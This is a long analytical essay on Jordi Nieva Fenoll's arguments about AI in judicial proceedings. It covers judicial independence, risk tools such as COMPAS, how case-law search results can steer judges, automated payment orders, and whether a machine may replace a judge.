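# Jordi Nieva Fenoll on judicial independence and whether AI can replace the judge

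## The 2018 book and the meaning of judicial independence when a machine helps decide

Jordi Nieva Fenoll is a professor at the University of Barcelona who specializes in procedural law, which governs how courts conduct cases. His book *Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial* ("Artificial intelligence and judicial proceedings", 2018) was one of the first in Spanish on the use of AI in court, and he has since developed its argument in several articles. In these works, he examines what happens to the judge, and to judicial independence, when software helps decide cases.

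Judicial independence is the judge's freedom from outside pressure, including pressure from government, political parties, the media or colleagues. A judge's independence is compromised if she expects to be denied a promotion for ruling against a ministry. Impartiality is the judge's lack of favour or hostility towards either party. It is compromised if she hears a cousin's lawsuit, even without outside pressure. Software assists a judge when it produces a suggestion, such as a list of precedents or a risk score, and the judge decides. It replaces the judge when its output is the decision.

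Nieva Fenoll thinks AI brings together independence and impartiality, which lawyers usually treat as separate. His argument begins with a description of what judges actually do.

### Processing a case and judging it

The book opens by distinguishing between processing a case, which covers handling the file and searching for information, and judging it, the mental activity that leads to a decision. The Chilean lawyer Onfray Vivanco (2019) reviews the book chapter by chapter in *Recesiones bibliográficas*. He quotes Nieva Fenoll as saying that processing is not very complex and that most of the unknowns lie in judging, though Nieva Fenoll does not regard judging as closed to AI.

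The same chapter lists four kinds of decision that a machine could take: procedural steps, the admission of evidence in civil cases, the admission and resolution of appeals under *certiorari* (a system in which a high court chooses which appeals to hear), and enforcement, which means collecting what a judgment awards. To enforce a judgment, the court has to find the debtor's property, leave out whatever the law exempts from seizure and sell something to pay the creditor. According to Onfray Vivanco, Nieva Fenoll would compile all the exemptions and all the saleable assets in a single algorithm, which would greatly simplify the work provided that banks and public registers keep their data in order. *Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial* (Nieva-Fenoll, 2022), an article with the same main title as the book, adds a rule for choosing among the assets: the greatest benefit to the creditor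 with the least possible harm to the debtor. Onfray Vivanco reports that a later chapter of the book extends the idea to checking whether a court has already decided a dispute or has the same one pending, since this largely involves comparing records.

Some of the tasks on this list are more than clerical. Refusing to admit a document may decide a civil case, and resolving an appeal is judging on any ordinary view. The listed tasks seem to be those where the answer varies little from case to case, or where a machine can reach it by comparing data. Onfray Vivanco finds a similar test in the chapter on judgments, where Nieva Fenoll would automate legal argument only in simple procedures where the law always applies in the same way.

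The book's thesis is that AI helps to write judgments but does not hand them down, "at least not usually", which leaves room for it to decide repetitive cases. According to Onfray Vivanco's review, software can establish what a document literally says, but a person is still needed to interpret it in context. In an expert's report, a well-designed tool could find wrong calculations, disproportionate measurements or conclusions that do not match the expert's own data, all of which a judge would have trouble spotting. The judge would supervise and complete the machine's work, much as judges now choose among the precedents that a search engine returns. As courts come to trust such tools, Nieva Fenoll expects the reasons for judgment, the written explanation a court must give for its decision, to shrink to whatever the machine did not supply. He sees this as a drawback because he considers those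 reasons essential to a party's defence and to preventing arbitrary rulings.

### Judges who already decide mechanically

Nieva Fenoll argues that judges, like machines, often decide by formula, though many readers would disagree. In a line that Onfray Vivanco quotes, he says that a judge today is on many occasions "much more mechanical than a machine".

In the book's second chapter, Nieva Fenoll bases his explanation on the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who studied heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to decide without working through all the information. He discusses four of them. With representativeness, people judge a case by its resemblance to a familiar type. With availability, they think examples that come easily to mind are more common than they are. With anchoring, they base an estimate on the first figure they hear, which in a criminal court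 might be the sentence the prosecutor requests. With affect, they let liking or dislike replace assessment. According to Onfray Vivanco, the more cases judges carry, the more mechanical their decisions become and the more prone they are to these shortcuts.

The Spanish article of 2022 describes the same thing in the courtroom. Judges work from templates and paste in passages from case-law databases. They assess witnesses by intuition, which is traditionally excused on the ground that the judge has direct contact with the witness. Nieva Fenoll writes that judges often sense what really happened and then fit the reasons to the result that seems just, and that the higher court reviewing the ruling may be equally intuitive. He compares this with medicine before diagnostic tests, when doctors relied on their "clinical eye". Nieva Fenoll (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y justicia*, adds that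 court staff have for decades handled the most repetitive cases in full, including the judgment.

Many lawyers will recognize this description, but it is unclear how widely it applies. Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics are features of human thinking in general, and the 2022 article includes no count of judgments to show how often these heuristics, or copied text, decide cases in Spain. Nieva-Fenoll complains in the same article about a lack of field studies on case law.

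The claim also supports two conclusions. Where a judge merely signs a template, a machine that fills it in takes little away from the judge's role, which supports automating repetitive matters. In other cases, the claim is a reason to want a tool that corrects the judge's habits, and Onfray Vivanco reports that Nieva Fenoll wants AI to help people discover and overcome their most common errors of thought. Nieva Fenoll does not assume that machines are free of such errors. He thinks confirmation bias, the tendency to look for whatever supports a belief one already holds, is easier to correct in people than in machines. He also does not want to remove every human element from judging. The book describes judging as a combination of knowledge, hypothesis testing, heuristics and emotions, which complete the justice of the particular case.

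### How independence and impartiality merge

That last point is in tension with the book's best-known argument, that emotion is what the law protects the judge from. Nieva Fenoll discusses independence in the chapter on judgments and impartiality in the chapter on human rights, where he claims in a heading that the two "are equivalent in a context of artificial intelligence". The next heading joins them with a slash. The Italian edition, *Intelligenza artificiale e processo*, and the revised second Brazilian edition, *Inteligência artificial e processo judicial* (2025), have the same six chapters and the same heading about equivalence.

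The full argument appears in an English article, Nieva-Fenoll (2022), in *Technology and fundamental rights in the judicial process*, which begins with human judges. Nieva-Fenoll argues that governments, journalists, social networks and the prevailing opinion among colleagues endanger a judge's independence because they act on the judge's emotions, including fear. Partiality, in his view, almost always comes from affection or hatred. As evidence he cites the statutory grounds for disqualifying a judge, which in Spain include kinship, friendship and enmity. Independence and impartiality therefore both protect the objectivity of the decision from the judge's emotions.

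Nieva Fenoll then considers a machine in the judge's place. In his account, emotions are a biological survival mechanism that draws people towards what sustains life and away from what threatens it. A machine has no self-awareness, so it has no emotions. A litigant can mislead it with false information but cannot frighten it or move it to pity. Independence and impartiality coincide in a machine because it lacks emotions, the one thing that could disturb either.

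The inference from "no emotions" to "no influence" fits a program that applies fixed rules better than it fits the language models that came into wide use after the article appeared. Those models can change their answers with the wording and tone of a request, so a party's rhetoric might alter the output even though the system feels nothing.

Somebody also has to write the algorithm, so a decision free of the judge's emotions may carry the programmer's instead. Onfray Vivanco reports a similar point from the 2018 book, that the programmer's ideology can decisively shape the algorithm. Nieva-Fenoll concludes that the IT professional needs to be controlled more than the judge, whether the machine assists the judge or replaces them. In *Artificial intelligence and fundamental rights in the judicial process*, he warns that if a tool such as COMPAS, an American program that scores the risk of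 reoffending, shapes the judge's view, the judgment really belongs to whoever configured the tool, and independence becomes "a mere theory".

Even a perfectly neutral programmer would not remove emotion altogether. The algorithm would reproduce the law, and laws express what legislators felt to be fair at the time. Nieva-Fenoll sees this as an advantage, because nobody could bend the law afterwards and people could predict the result of a lawsuit. But law has to change with the times, and judges adapt it by attending to the details of each case, whereas AI tends to fossilise past decisions, as he already complained in the book.

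For that work he wants judges to have empathy, meaning that they share the community's feeling about what is fair. So independence, as he understands it, protects judges from some emotions but requires them to have others. A machine has neither kind, which for now counts both for and against it as a judge. He imagines software that might one day measure public feeling through social networks, but the short restatement calls this "completely impossible" today.

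### Tenure, appointment and accountability

The opening premise, that independence is fundamentally about emotion, is the most open to doubt. Article 117 of the Spanish Constitution describes judges as independent, irremovable, accountable and subject only to the rule of law. These words describe a judge's legal position, not an emotional state. A judge whom the government can dismiss at will is not independent, even if he or she feels calm about it. Nieva-Fenoll could reply that the purpose of secure tenure is to free judges from fear. That is a reasonable answer for human judges, since pressure can only change their decisions by affecting their minds. It fails for software, because someone who can rewrite the code can change the decisions without frightening anybody.

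Nieva-Fenoll's worry about programmers also implies that independence requires more than freedom from emotion, which a machine judge would have in full. He warns that a company nobody elected might come to own the justice system, and that computer professionals lack the guarantees that protect judges. In the 2024 text, he wants programmers to have the same guarantees. These concerns are about appointment and control, since a firm can adjust an algorithm to its commercial advantage without emotion playing any part.

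Once the concern shifts to the programmer, independence and impartiality can again exist without each other. Suppose a ministry can change a court program whenever it likes but has never done so, and the program treats landlords and tenants alike. Its output is impartial even though its makers are not independent. If a team beyond any minister's reach trains a program on old rulings that were unfairly hard on tenants, the output is partial despite the makers' independence. The first case calls for rules on who may instruct the programmers, and the second for tests of the results. Onfray Vivanco's summary of the book includes a demand about results, that algorithms treat people equally and do not discriminate, which does not depend on anyone's feelings.

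Pineros Polo (2024), in *El juez-robot y su encaje en la Constitución española*, discusses independence and impartiality in separate sections. She argues that the Constitution reserves the power to judge to judges and magistrates and designs the judiciary around natural persons, so independence in the constitutional sense can hardly fit a robot judge. On impartiality she is close to Nieva Fenoll. Analysts and developers may leave a personal imprint on what they build, which weakens the apparent advantage of a machine without feelings. Cardamone (2026), in *L’uso dell’intelligenza artificiale e la protezione di diritti fondamentali*, a study of the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, concludes that AI cannot replace the human judge because it lacks independence, impartiality and the capacity to evaluate. This seems to contradict the description of a machine as immune to influence,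 but the two are compatible if independence means an ability to resist pressure, since a machine can be immune to influence without having that ability.

Nieva Fenoll observes that written law has long brought something from outside the judge into every ruling, which makes the algorithm look less novel. Onfray Vivanco objects, in half a sentence, that an algorithm, unlike a statute, is not law. The objection deserves a fuller explanation. Obeying a statute does not compromise a judge's independence, because the Constitution subjects judges only to the law. A programmer's choice about which past cases count as similar has no such authority, so a judge who follows it is yielding to an outside influence.

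Accountability is the hardest element to fit into an account of judicial independence based on emotion. In *Problemas legales del juez robot desde una perspectiva procesal y orgánica*, the text of a 2022 lecture, Gómez Colomer asks who will answer for the damage when a judging machine gets a ruling wrong. A review in *Recenciones bibliograficas* (2025) identifies the central problem of his book on the robot judge as protecting judicial independence against AI. Judges are restrained partly by fear of sanctions, but a program has no emotions and nothing to lose, which makes his question about responsibility harder to answer.

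## How a tool that only advises can steer the judge

In his 2022 English article, Nieva-Fenoll argues that software can influence rulings even when a human judge makes every one. He discusses two kinds of program already in use, one that finds past rulings and one that estimates how dangerous a person is. In both cases the machine "simply makes a proposal", but he thinks the proposal can largely determine the decision.

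### What the search engine leaves out

When a judge searches for earlier rulings by keyword or topic, the program returns the cases that its algorithm rates as relevant. Nieva-Fenoll argues that this selection can lead the judge towards one decision and rule out others. Few people read rulings far down the list, so a minority view may disappear. The algorithm could also spread a marginal view by placing it near the top.

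An invented example shows how fast this could happen, even if the law stays the same. Suppose Spanish courts have decided 100 cases about a clause in mortgage contracts, 70 for the bank and 30 for the borrower. The search engine puts the most-cited rulings first, and its first page shows nine rulings for the bank and one for the borrower. If judges read only that page and decide the next 100 cases in the same proportion, borrowers will have won 40 of 200 cases, and their share will have fallen from 30% to 20%. If the first page then shows ten rulings for the bank and judges follow them in the next 100 cases, the share drops to 13%. If the first page had instead shown five rulings for each side at the start, the borrowers' share would have risen to 40% after the first 100 new cases.

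Judges weigh the reasons given in a ruling and the rank of the court, rather than simply following the view that appears most often in the search results. A lawyer who needs the ruling on page six also has a strong motive to find it. Editors of printed law reports also chose which rulings to publish. Nieva-Fenoll does not measure how much search results influence judges, so the risk is plausible but not established. But careful checking gives little protection against it, because a judge can study every ruling on the list and still not learn about one that is missing.

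Some Spanish judges share the concern. In *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial* (Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, 2026), a bulletin of the association Juezas y Jueces para la Democracia, Montalbán Losada, a judge in Murcia, says the serious threat is that judges keep signing their rulings while gradually losing intellectual authorship of them, because a technical system has already selected the sources and ranked the arguments.

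Language models can also supply rulings that never existed. *Los jueces y la IA*, a column in the Mexican newspaper Cuarto Poder, mentions rulings in Colombia and India that were set aside because they cited non-existent sources. A judge can catch an invented case by looking it up, but an omission is harder to catch.

### COMPAS and the score nobody could check

According to Nieva Fenoll, COMPAS takes 137 items into account, and its American developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the method secret as intellectual property. The items cover sensitive matters such as a person's origin, social surroundings and political opinions. He thinks such tools sort people crudely into the dangerous and the harmless, which inclines the judge to see more danger than a proper assessment would. The judge then receives a common prejudice against some group in the form of a number. He adds that judges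 sometimes use a defendant's profile to strengthen evidence of guilt that has not quite convinced them, so a score could influence the verdict as well as bail or parole.

Eric Loomis challenged the secrecy in Wisconsin, where a court had sentenced him to prison after seeing a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. He argued that he could not contest a score without knowing how the company calculated it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the score but not to let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits. Nieva-Fenoll thinks the ruling did not address the real problem, which is the influence of whoever sets up the algorithm. The court's solution works only if a judge can read a score, give it limited weight and still decide independently.

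Also in 2016, Larson, Mattu and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a study of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among the people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) asked people recruited online to predict from short descriptions whether defendants would reoffend. Their pooled predictions were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Nieva Fenoll concludes that the tool is no more accurate than a human being and is "undoubtedly racist". He also suspects its makers of targeting certain groups on purpose, but offers no direct evidence.

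Later research has weakened the comparison with lay people. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk-assessment tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) say the lay people's good result probably came from the design of the experiment. Participants learned after each guess whether it was right, but judges get no such feedback. In studies without it, people did considerably worse. Participants also saw only a few relevant facts, whereas a judge has to pick these out from police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court.

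The dispute over racial bias was partly about what fairness means. Northpointe replied to ProPublica that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Another invented example shows how both sides could be right. Groups A and B each have 100 defendants, of whom 50 reoffend in group A and 20 in group B. A tool labels 60 people in group A as high risk, and 36 of them reoffend. It labels 20 people in group B as high risk, and 12 of them reoffend. The label is therefore right 60% of the time in both groups. But the tool also labels as high risk 24 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend (48%), compared with only 8 of the 80 in group B (10%). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that no tool can satisfy both ideas of fairness at once, except in highly unusual circumstances such as equal reoffending rates.

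This makes "undoubtedly racist" too strong a finding about the software, but it does not show that COMPAS is fair. Someone has to choose which kind of error matters more, and when the tool is secret, the company makes that choice and neither the judge nor the defendant can examine it.

### How convictions feed the next score

Nieva Fenoll also worries that these tools could develop a machine's version of confirmation bias over time. If scores encourage judges to convict more people from a certain group, those convictions enter the data. The group then looks more dangerous, so its members receive higher scores and judges convict more of them.

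Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe problems that would make such errors hard to discover. A court can see whether someone reoffends only if it releases that person. When a tool overestimates the danger and the judge orders detention, the mistake stays hidden. Researchers also often count new arrests as reoffending, and arrests depend partly on how many police officers an area has.

However, Nieva Fenoll has in mind tools whose data grow automatically through machine learning, and those seem to be rare in this field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most risk-assessment tools in use rely on older statistical methods, and that COMPAS appears to be close to a simple sum of weighted factors. Such a formula does not change after each conviction. The feedback loop can still run more slowly, through the criminal record that counts towards a defendant's next score, or when developers recalculate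 the weights from newer cases. It also depends on judges acting on the scores they receive.

### How often judges follow the advice

The usual explanation for why judges might defer to a tool that only advises them is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Nieva-Fenoll writes only that a powerful tool can "condition" a judge's judgment. He uses the phrase "mental laziness" for a more distant future, in which the machine decides and the judge merely confirms that the result looks right. He wants mechanisms that force judges to think in that situation.

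So far, judges have proved harder to steer than this suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk-assessment tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they find no evidence of over-reliance. Their strongest evidence is the first randomized field trial, which covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, an American score for people awaiting trial. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the researchers gave the judge the scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases. Judges who received the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates in anticipating reoffending did not differ significantly from those in cases without it.

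The 70% figure does not measure how often the recommendation changed a decision, because a judge who had never seen it might have decided many of those cases the same way. Comparing error rates is more informative, but it does not measure influence directly either, because advice could improve some decisions and worsen as many others, leaving the error rate unchanged.

Virginia introduced a risk-assessment tool for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the economists Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often overrode its advice and that its influence declined over the years. They estimated that full compliance would have led to shorter sentences, less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. The tool recommended more leniency than judges were willing to give, so a score does not always push towards severity. By contrast,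 Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis of the Public Safety Assessment trial suggests that the tool's recommendations on cash bail were unnecessarily harsh, which fits Nieva-Fenoll's account better.

Overriding the tool is not always a sign of good judgment. In Virginia, judges departed from the advice in ways that led to longer sentences for Black offenders, and the review suggests that prejudice may explain this. The review also reports a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues (2025), which found that some did better than the algorithm. These judges released fewer people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

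These results weaken the claim that a judgment made with COMPAS really belongs to whoever configured the tool, because a judge who often rejects the score has not handed over the decision. But they support Nieva Fenoll's other complaint, that judges left to themselves rely on intuition and dislike. They have no bearing on his search-engine argument, because a judge who can reject a score she sees still cannot correct for a ruling the search engine never showed her.

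Trials that provide scores for only some defendants may also understate the effect of a tool that covers everyone. This would happen if judges respond more to recommendations as they see them in a larger share of their cases, which *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) assumes in its model. The decline in Virginia suggests the opposite.

Judges may also misjudge how independent they are. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of eight judges, cites earlier work in which people underestimated how much algorithmic advice affected them. One of the eight felt more obliged to follow the recommendations than the training required. Judges were told in training that the final decision was theirs, but also that nobody could evaluate the model if judges never followed it. An instruction like that is outside pressure in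 the ordinary sense, and it would compromise independence even if the software were perfect.

Language models give a different kind of advice, and one of the most detailed tests of it used law students rather than judges. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for checking debt claims in Los Angeles in which the defendant has not responded. For each legal requirement, it proposes "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the supporting passage from the file. The researchers randomly assigned 66 students to work with or without the assistant, and gave each student 12 cases and up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. They accepted some wrong recommendations that students working alone would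 have avoided, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

This is automation bias on a small scale, and the benefit of correct advice outweighed it. The result may not hold in courts, because the Los Angeles court's own attorneys have about four minutes per case, which leaves less time to open the file and check. But they have more experience than the students, which could help them spot errors.

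Evidence from Spain would be more useful for Nieva Fenoll's argument than any of these American studies. Catalonia uses RisCanvi, which he mentions as one of the less controversial tools, to estimate the risk of violence in prison and of reoffending. The most relevant evidence would show how often staff depart from its result, and whether they do so after examining the case or out of habit.

### Criteria and alerts instead of answers

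Nieva Fenoll's remedy is to change what the tool produces. In the 2022 Spanish article, he imagines software that helps a judge assess a witness. It would prompt the judge to enter a view on how far away the witness was, how good the light was, and whether the witness was under stress or had taken any substance, and it would raise alerts along the way. The result would be the judge's own assessment, guided by the tool, rather than a forecast of whether the witness is credible.

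The text republished in 2024 applies the idea more widely. For expert evidence, the tool would list the Daubert criteria, which American courts use to test whether an expert's method is scientifically sound. For the risk of reoffending, it would list factors from the psychology of personality, for which Nieva Fenoll cites an article about RisCanvi. The tool must not make assessments "that the judge can copy", so he would keep much of the knowledge behind a risk-assessment tool but discard the score.

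Copying is already a practical problem. In *Copiar y pegar*, Giammalva Bonfigli discusses a 2025 ruling by a criminal court in Esquel, Argentina, that annulled a conviction because of improper use of generative AI. He contrasts it with a 2024 ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court, which accepted the use of such a tool under certain conditions.

The Los Angeles experiment indirectly tests Nieva Fenoll's remedy. Students without the assistant worked roughly as he proposes, with a checklist of the legal requirements but no suggested answers. They rejected 73% of the claims with the most serious defects. Their cases came from a set of 188 that the court had already decided. In a random sample of 92 of these, the court had rejected none, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects of that kind. The checklist may have helped the students, but so may their extra time. Students who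 also received suggested answers were more accurate still. Banning assessments that a judge can copy could therefore reduce accuracy where the judge only has to compare a date or an amount with a document. A ban makes more sense for the credibility of a witness, where the judge cannot confirm the machine's answer from the file.

A list of criteria can also steer a judge. Whoever writes the list decides what the judge will think about, and the judge may overlook a factor missing from it, just as they may overlook a ruling missing from the search results. Nieva Fenoll partly addresses this by suggesting that software could also propose several hypotheses about what happened, so that the judge does not just look for confirmation of one. He accepts that these hypotheses would come from past cases and could repeat past mistakes in new cases.

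Alerts raise a similar difficulty. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) suggests that AI could flag decisions that depart from the usual pattern in ways that may indicate bias, so that judges reflect before they finalize a sentence. The language models it tested seemed modestly fairer than people in some respects, but varied too much for immediate use in court. Even a reliable system would tend to flag judges who depart from the majority for good reasons. Nieva Fenoll's alerts avoid this as long as they point to a question the judge has not considered and do not compare the judge's answer with other judges' decisions.

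According to the editorial in the bulletin by Montalbán Losada and colleagues, Piñeiro Vilas would add "cognitive independence" to the classical idea of judicial independence. A judge has it if she can form her own view, understand the reasons for a recommendation and depart from it when the case requires. This covers the tired judge who accepts a score without checking it, a case that Nieva Fenoll's account handles badly because it centres on emotion. Such a judge may feel neither fear nor favour, but she has not made up her own mind.

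Her standard is hard to meet, however. In the study of eight judges, some received extra training on explanations that showed which facts would have changed a defendant's score. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* reports that these judges could then summarize the explanations correctly, but that the training did not alter their decisions. Understanding a recommendation may therefore have little effect on a judge's decision unless the judge also has a reason and enough time to question it.

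## Whether a machine may take the judge's place

Although Nieva Fenoll warns against assessments that a judge can copy, he would let a machine replace the judge in some cases. In his 2022 Spanish article, he accepts the automation of procedure but rejects the automation of judging "except in truly repetitive cases". He calls this an ethical limit that nobody should ever cross.

Nieva-Fenoll's examples of repetitive cases are mass claims against banks, many evictions and nearly all payment order cases. The payment order procedure (in Spain, *monitorio*) is a fast court procedure for claiming documented debts. The creditor files much the same documents each time, with different names and amounts, the debtor usually does not reply, and the ruling is easy to predict. In the English article, he considers the danger of replacing the judge minimal in such cases, because judges already resolve them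 bureaucratically.

Repetition cannot be the only test of whether a machine may decide a case. The English article also mentions pretrial detention as a "somewhat frightening" example of rulings whose reasons judges repeat from case to case, but Nieva Fenoll does not want a machine to send anyone to prison. The payment order is different because a document supports the debt and nobody disputes it. Even that narrower test does not fit his whole list, since a bank may well fight a mass claim. In the text republished in 2024, he leaves the choice to parliament, which would pass a law by a broad majority stating exactly which procedures a machine may decide and which it may never decide.

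### A payment order from claim to enforcement

Nieva Fenoll imagines an app that issues payment orders. Suppose a customer owes a plumber €1,200. The app already has the plumber's details, so she only enters the customer's full name and the sum, and uploads the invoice. The app sends the customer an order to pay within the legal deadline, with a warning that the dispute will go to court if he objects and that he may face a penalty if he loses there. If he pays, the matter ends, but if he does nothing, the plumber can enforce the order without any judge having read the invoice.

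Software then handles enforcement too. Nieva Fenoll estimates that cases that now take months or years could finish in about ten days. Debtors who count on slow courts would no longer have a reason to put off paying.

In 2023 Nieva Fenoll added that judges must be able to halt the process if they find that a case is different, and that the system needs alerts for such cases. Enforcement would also stop if, for example, someone else claimed to own the car that the software had chosen to sell. He thinks software could handle most complications over marital property or registered charges, but these too might have to wait for a judge if the debtor gave notice or the system raised an alert.

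The safeguard works only if somebody notices the problem. A debtor's silence may mean he owes the money, but it may also mean that the order went to an old address or that he did not understand it. Courts can also miss serious defects in uncontested claims, as Worledge and colleagues found in Los Angeles. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court handling a payment order must be able to check a consumer contract for unfair default interest, even if the debtor has not objected. A program could run some of these checks, perhaps more reliably than a hurried official. But deciding what counts as unfair is judging, which even an uncontested case can require.

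Nieva Fenoll also expects some lawyers to file unusual material only to get a case out of the automatic procedure, and he would punish them for it. But an honest debtor has to file similar material to show that his case is different, so the penalties could deter the people the safeguard is meant to help.

Nieva Fenoll would extend the method to divorce. If one spouse applied and the other did not object, the platform would declare the divorce, calculate maintenance from official records and start dividing the property. The courts could adjust the financial terms later. Declaring an uncontested divorce is close to clerical work, but setting maintenance for a family with children is much harder to call repetitive.

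### The Estonian "robot judge"

Nieva Fenoll's main foreign example is Estonia. He finds its experience with automated judging of claims up to 7,000 euros somewhat disappointing, because the system had proved unusable in unusual cases. Many others also believed that Estonia had automated such judging. Vasdani (2019), in *Estonia set to introduce ‘AI judge’ in small claims court*, reported that the Estonian justice ministry had asked for help designing a "robot judge" for these disputes. The Spanish Supreme Court judge Antonio del Moral, in *Inteligencia artificial y justicia penal*, still cites Estonia as a country where AI resolves such claims.

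The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the 2019 report in Wired magazine misleading and states that the public sector never had such a project "or even an ambition". The ministry published it that February, three months before Nieva Fenoll's article appeared.

Estonia did plan to automate its payment order procedure, which handled around half of all civil cases. Court officials ran the procedure with software that tracked deadlines and generated and sent the documents. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), it is now semi-automated and covers claims of up to 8,000 euros. Algorithms prepare the payment orders from information the parties supply, and creditors can enforce these orders like judgments. People still check the court's jurisdiction and whether the debtor has properly received the documents. The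 official description includes no express notice to the parties that a semi-automated process produces the initial decision.

Estonia never had an AI judge, so it provides no evidence of one failing in unusual cases. It is better evidence for the other half of Nieva Fenoll's position, that a state can automate most of the procedure for an uncontested payment order. Estonia's chief justice, Villu Kõve, made nearly the same distinction in 2020. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice quotes him as saying that AI might resolve standard matters that leave no room for discretion, and that people would step in only for disputes or appeals. The country's court plan for 2024–2030 expects AI to help draft decisions, especially in standardized cases, but leaves final responsibility with judges.

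### What a human judge adds

For all other cases, Nieva Fenoll gives several reasons to keep a human judge. One is that law must be applied to situations lawmakers did not foresee. The English article describes the judge as a kind of legislator for the individual case. For instance, the first court to apply an old tenancy law to rooms let by the night through a website has no earlier decision to copy.

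A related worry is that a system built on past rulings would freeze case law. In the text first published in 2023, Nieva Fenoll considers a shortcut in which the state loads every judgment into a ChatGPT-style system that produces predicted rulings. He expects "an immense failure", because the system would inherit old errors and biases and add nothing new. This objection is strong against software that predicts what courts would have done, but weaker against software that starts from the statute and the facts. Nieva Fenoll himself also complains that human judges copy old rulings.

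He also thinks cases that look identical may differ in the parties' social and economic circumstances. Suppose two tenants each owe three months' rent, and one has savings while the other has just lost her job. A program that records only the debt will treat them alike. Its designers could add a question about income, but they can ask only about circumstances they think of, while a tenant can tell a judge about others. The difference also has to matter in law, since a judge isn't allowed to ignore the debt out of pity.

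Pity is close to the empathy that Nieva Fenoll expects of judges. In the 2022 Spanish article, he says that people trust judges, as fellow humans, to perceive a case with an empathy that statutes cannot always reflect in time. This could mean that a human judge understands the parties better than a machine does, which researchers could test. It could also mean that people accept a hard decision more readily from another human, which would be true even if a machine understood them perfectly.

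The right of defence is a party's right to be heard, bring evidence, answer the other side and challenge the decision. Nieva-Fenoll admits that a machine would improve parts of it. Many traditional guarantees exist to make a human judge pay attention, and a machine does not get distracted. It could also accept claims without formal obstacles and decide them without delay. But a party who loses would have to challenge how the algorithm works and explain why the case differs from those in its database. The state would have to disclose the algorithm, and the party would need an expert to examine it, which favours whoever can afford a better one. Tomás López (2025), in *Juzgar sin alma*, similarly argues that opaque algorithms undermine the duty to give reasons for judgment and make rulings harder to challenge.

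Nieva Fenoll fears that algorithms could undermine the presumption of innocence in criminal cases. If an algorithm has marked people with certain characteristics in advance, they may face pretrial measures at best and wrongful convictions at worst. He insists that courts must convict people for what they did, not for their profile. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection, because even if 95% of people with some profile were guilty, the profile would not show what any one of them had done.

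### A machine that reads public feeling

The English article also contains a thought experiment that seems to support the opposite view. Nieva-Fenoll imagines an AI that knows the whole legal system and can measure in real time what people consider fair. It would follow public feeling only when doing so did not falsify the facts or distort the law. He writes that a human judge's opinion is "variable and insecure", whereas the machine's rulings would be predictable and come with reasons and statistical support. He considers this obviously better "in scientific terms". The judge would become the guarantor of the algorithm, comparing its perception of a case with her own and reporting a malfunction when the two differed.

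That last task is odd, because if the machine really gauges public feeling better than the judge does, a disagreement suggests that the judge is wrong. Using her perception as the standard for finding malfunctions assumes that the machine is not better. She could still catch gross errors, such as a ruling that misreads a date, but she could not check the machine's supposedly superior reading of public feeling.

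Nieva-Fenoll's account of the law's role is also unclear. He relies on the law to restrain public feeling, yet he suggests that a machine able to determine what people think would make something so static unnecessary. Without the law, little would protect an unpopular defendant from the majority, and independence should shield judges from prevailing opinion, among other pressures. He expects that people would still want stability, so the algorithm would change how it decides only after a lasting consensus, which would protect defendants from sudden public anger but not from long-standing prejudice.

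The thought experiment is partly compatible with the ethical limit, because someone can believe that a machine would decide more consistently and still refuse to let it decide. The experiment assumes a neutral programmer, a correct algorithm and an accurate reading of public opinion, which real systems lack. "Better in scientific terms" also means more objective and predictable, and Nieva-Fenoll leaves open whether society wants such a world.

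Nieva Fenoll's claim that nobody should ever cross the limit does not fit. His main reason for it is that justice would pass from judges to programmers and whoever influences them, but the thought experiment assumes that danger away. A permanent limit needs a reason that would still hold if the algorithm were perfect. He comes closest to giving one in the text first published in 2023, where he writes that people have accepted a judge's personal criteria because the judge is "one of us". He calls the figure of the judge "eminently human" and thinks the appeal to a good human being disappears once an AI system takes over, even in the limited form he supports.

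### Bonet Navarro's redesigned court

Bonet Navarro (2023), a professor of procedural law in Valencia, argues in *El juicio y el prejuicio por la máquina* that most of the objections come from comparing the hardest kind of judging with weak, early technology. He agrees that a forecast drawn from similar cases is not a judgment. The forecast can help a client decide whether to sue, but a court has to establish the facts and apply the law to them.

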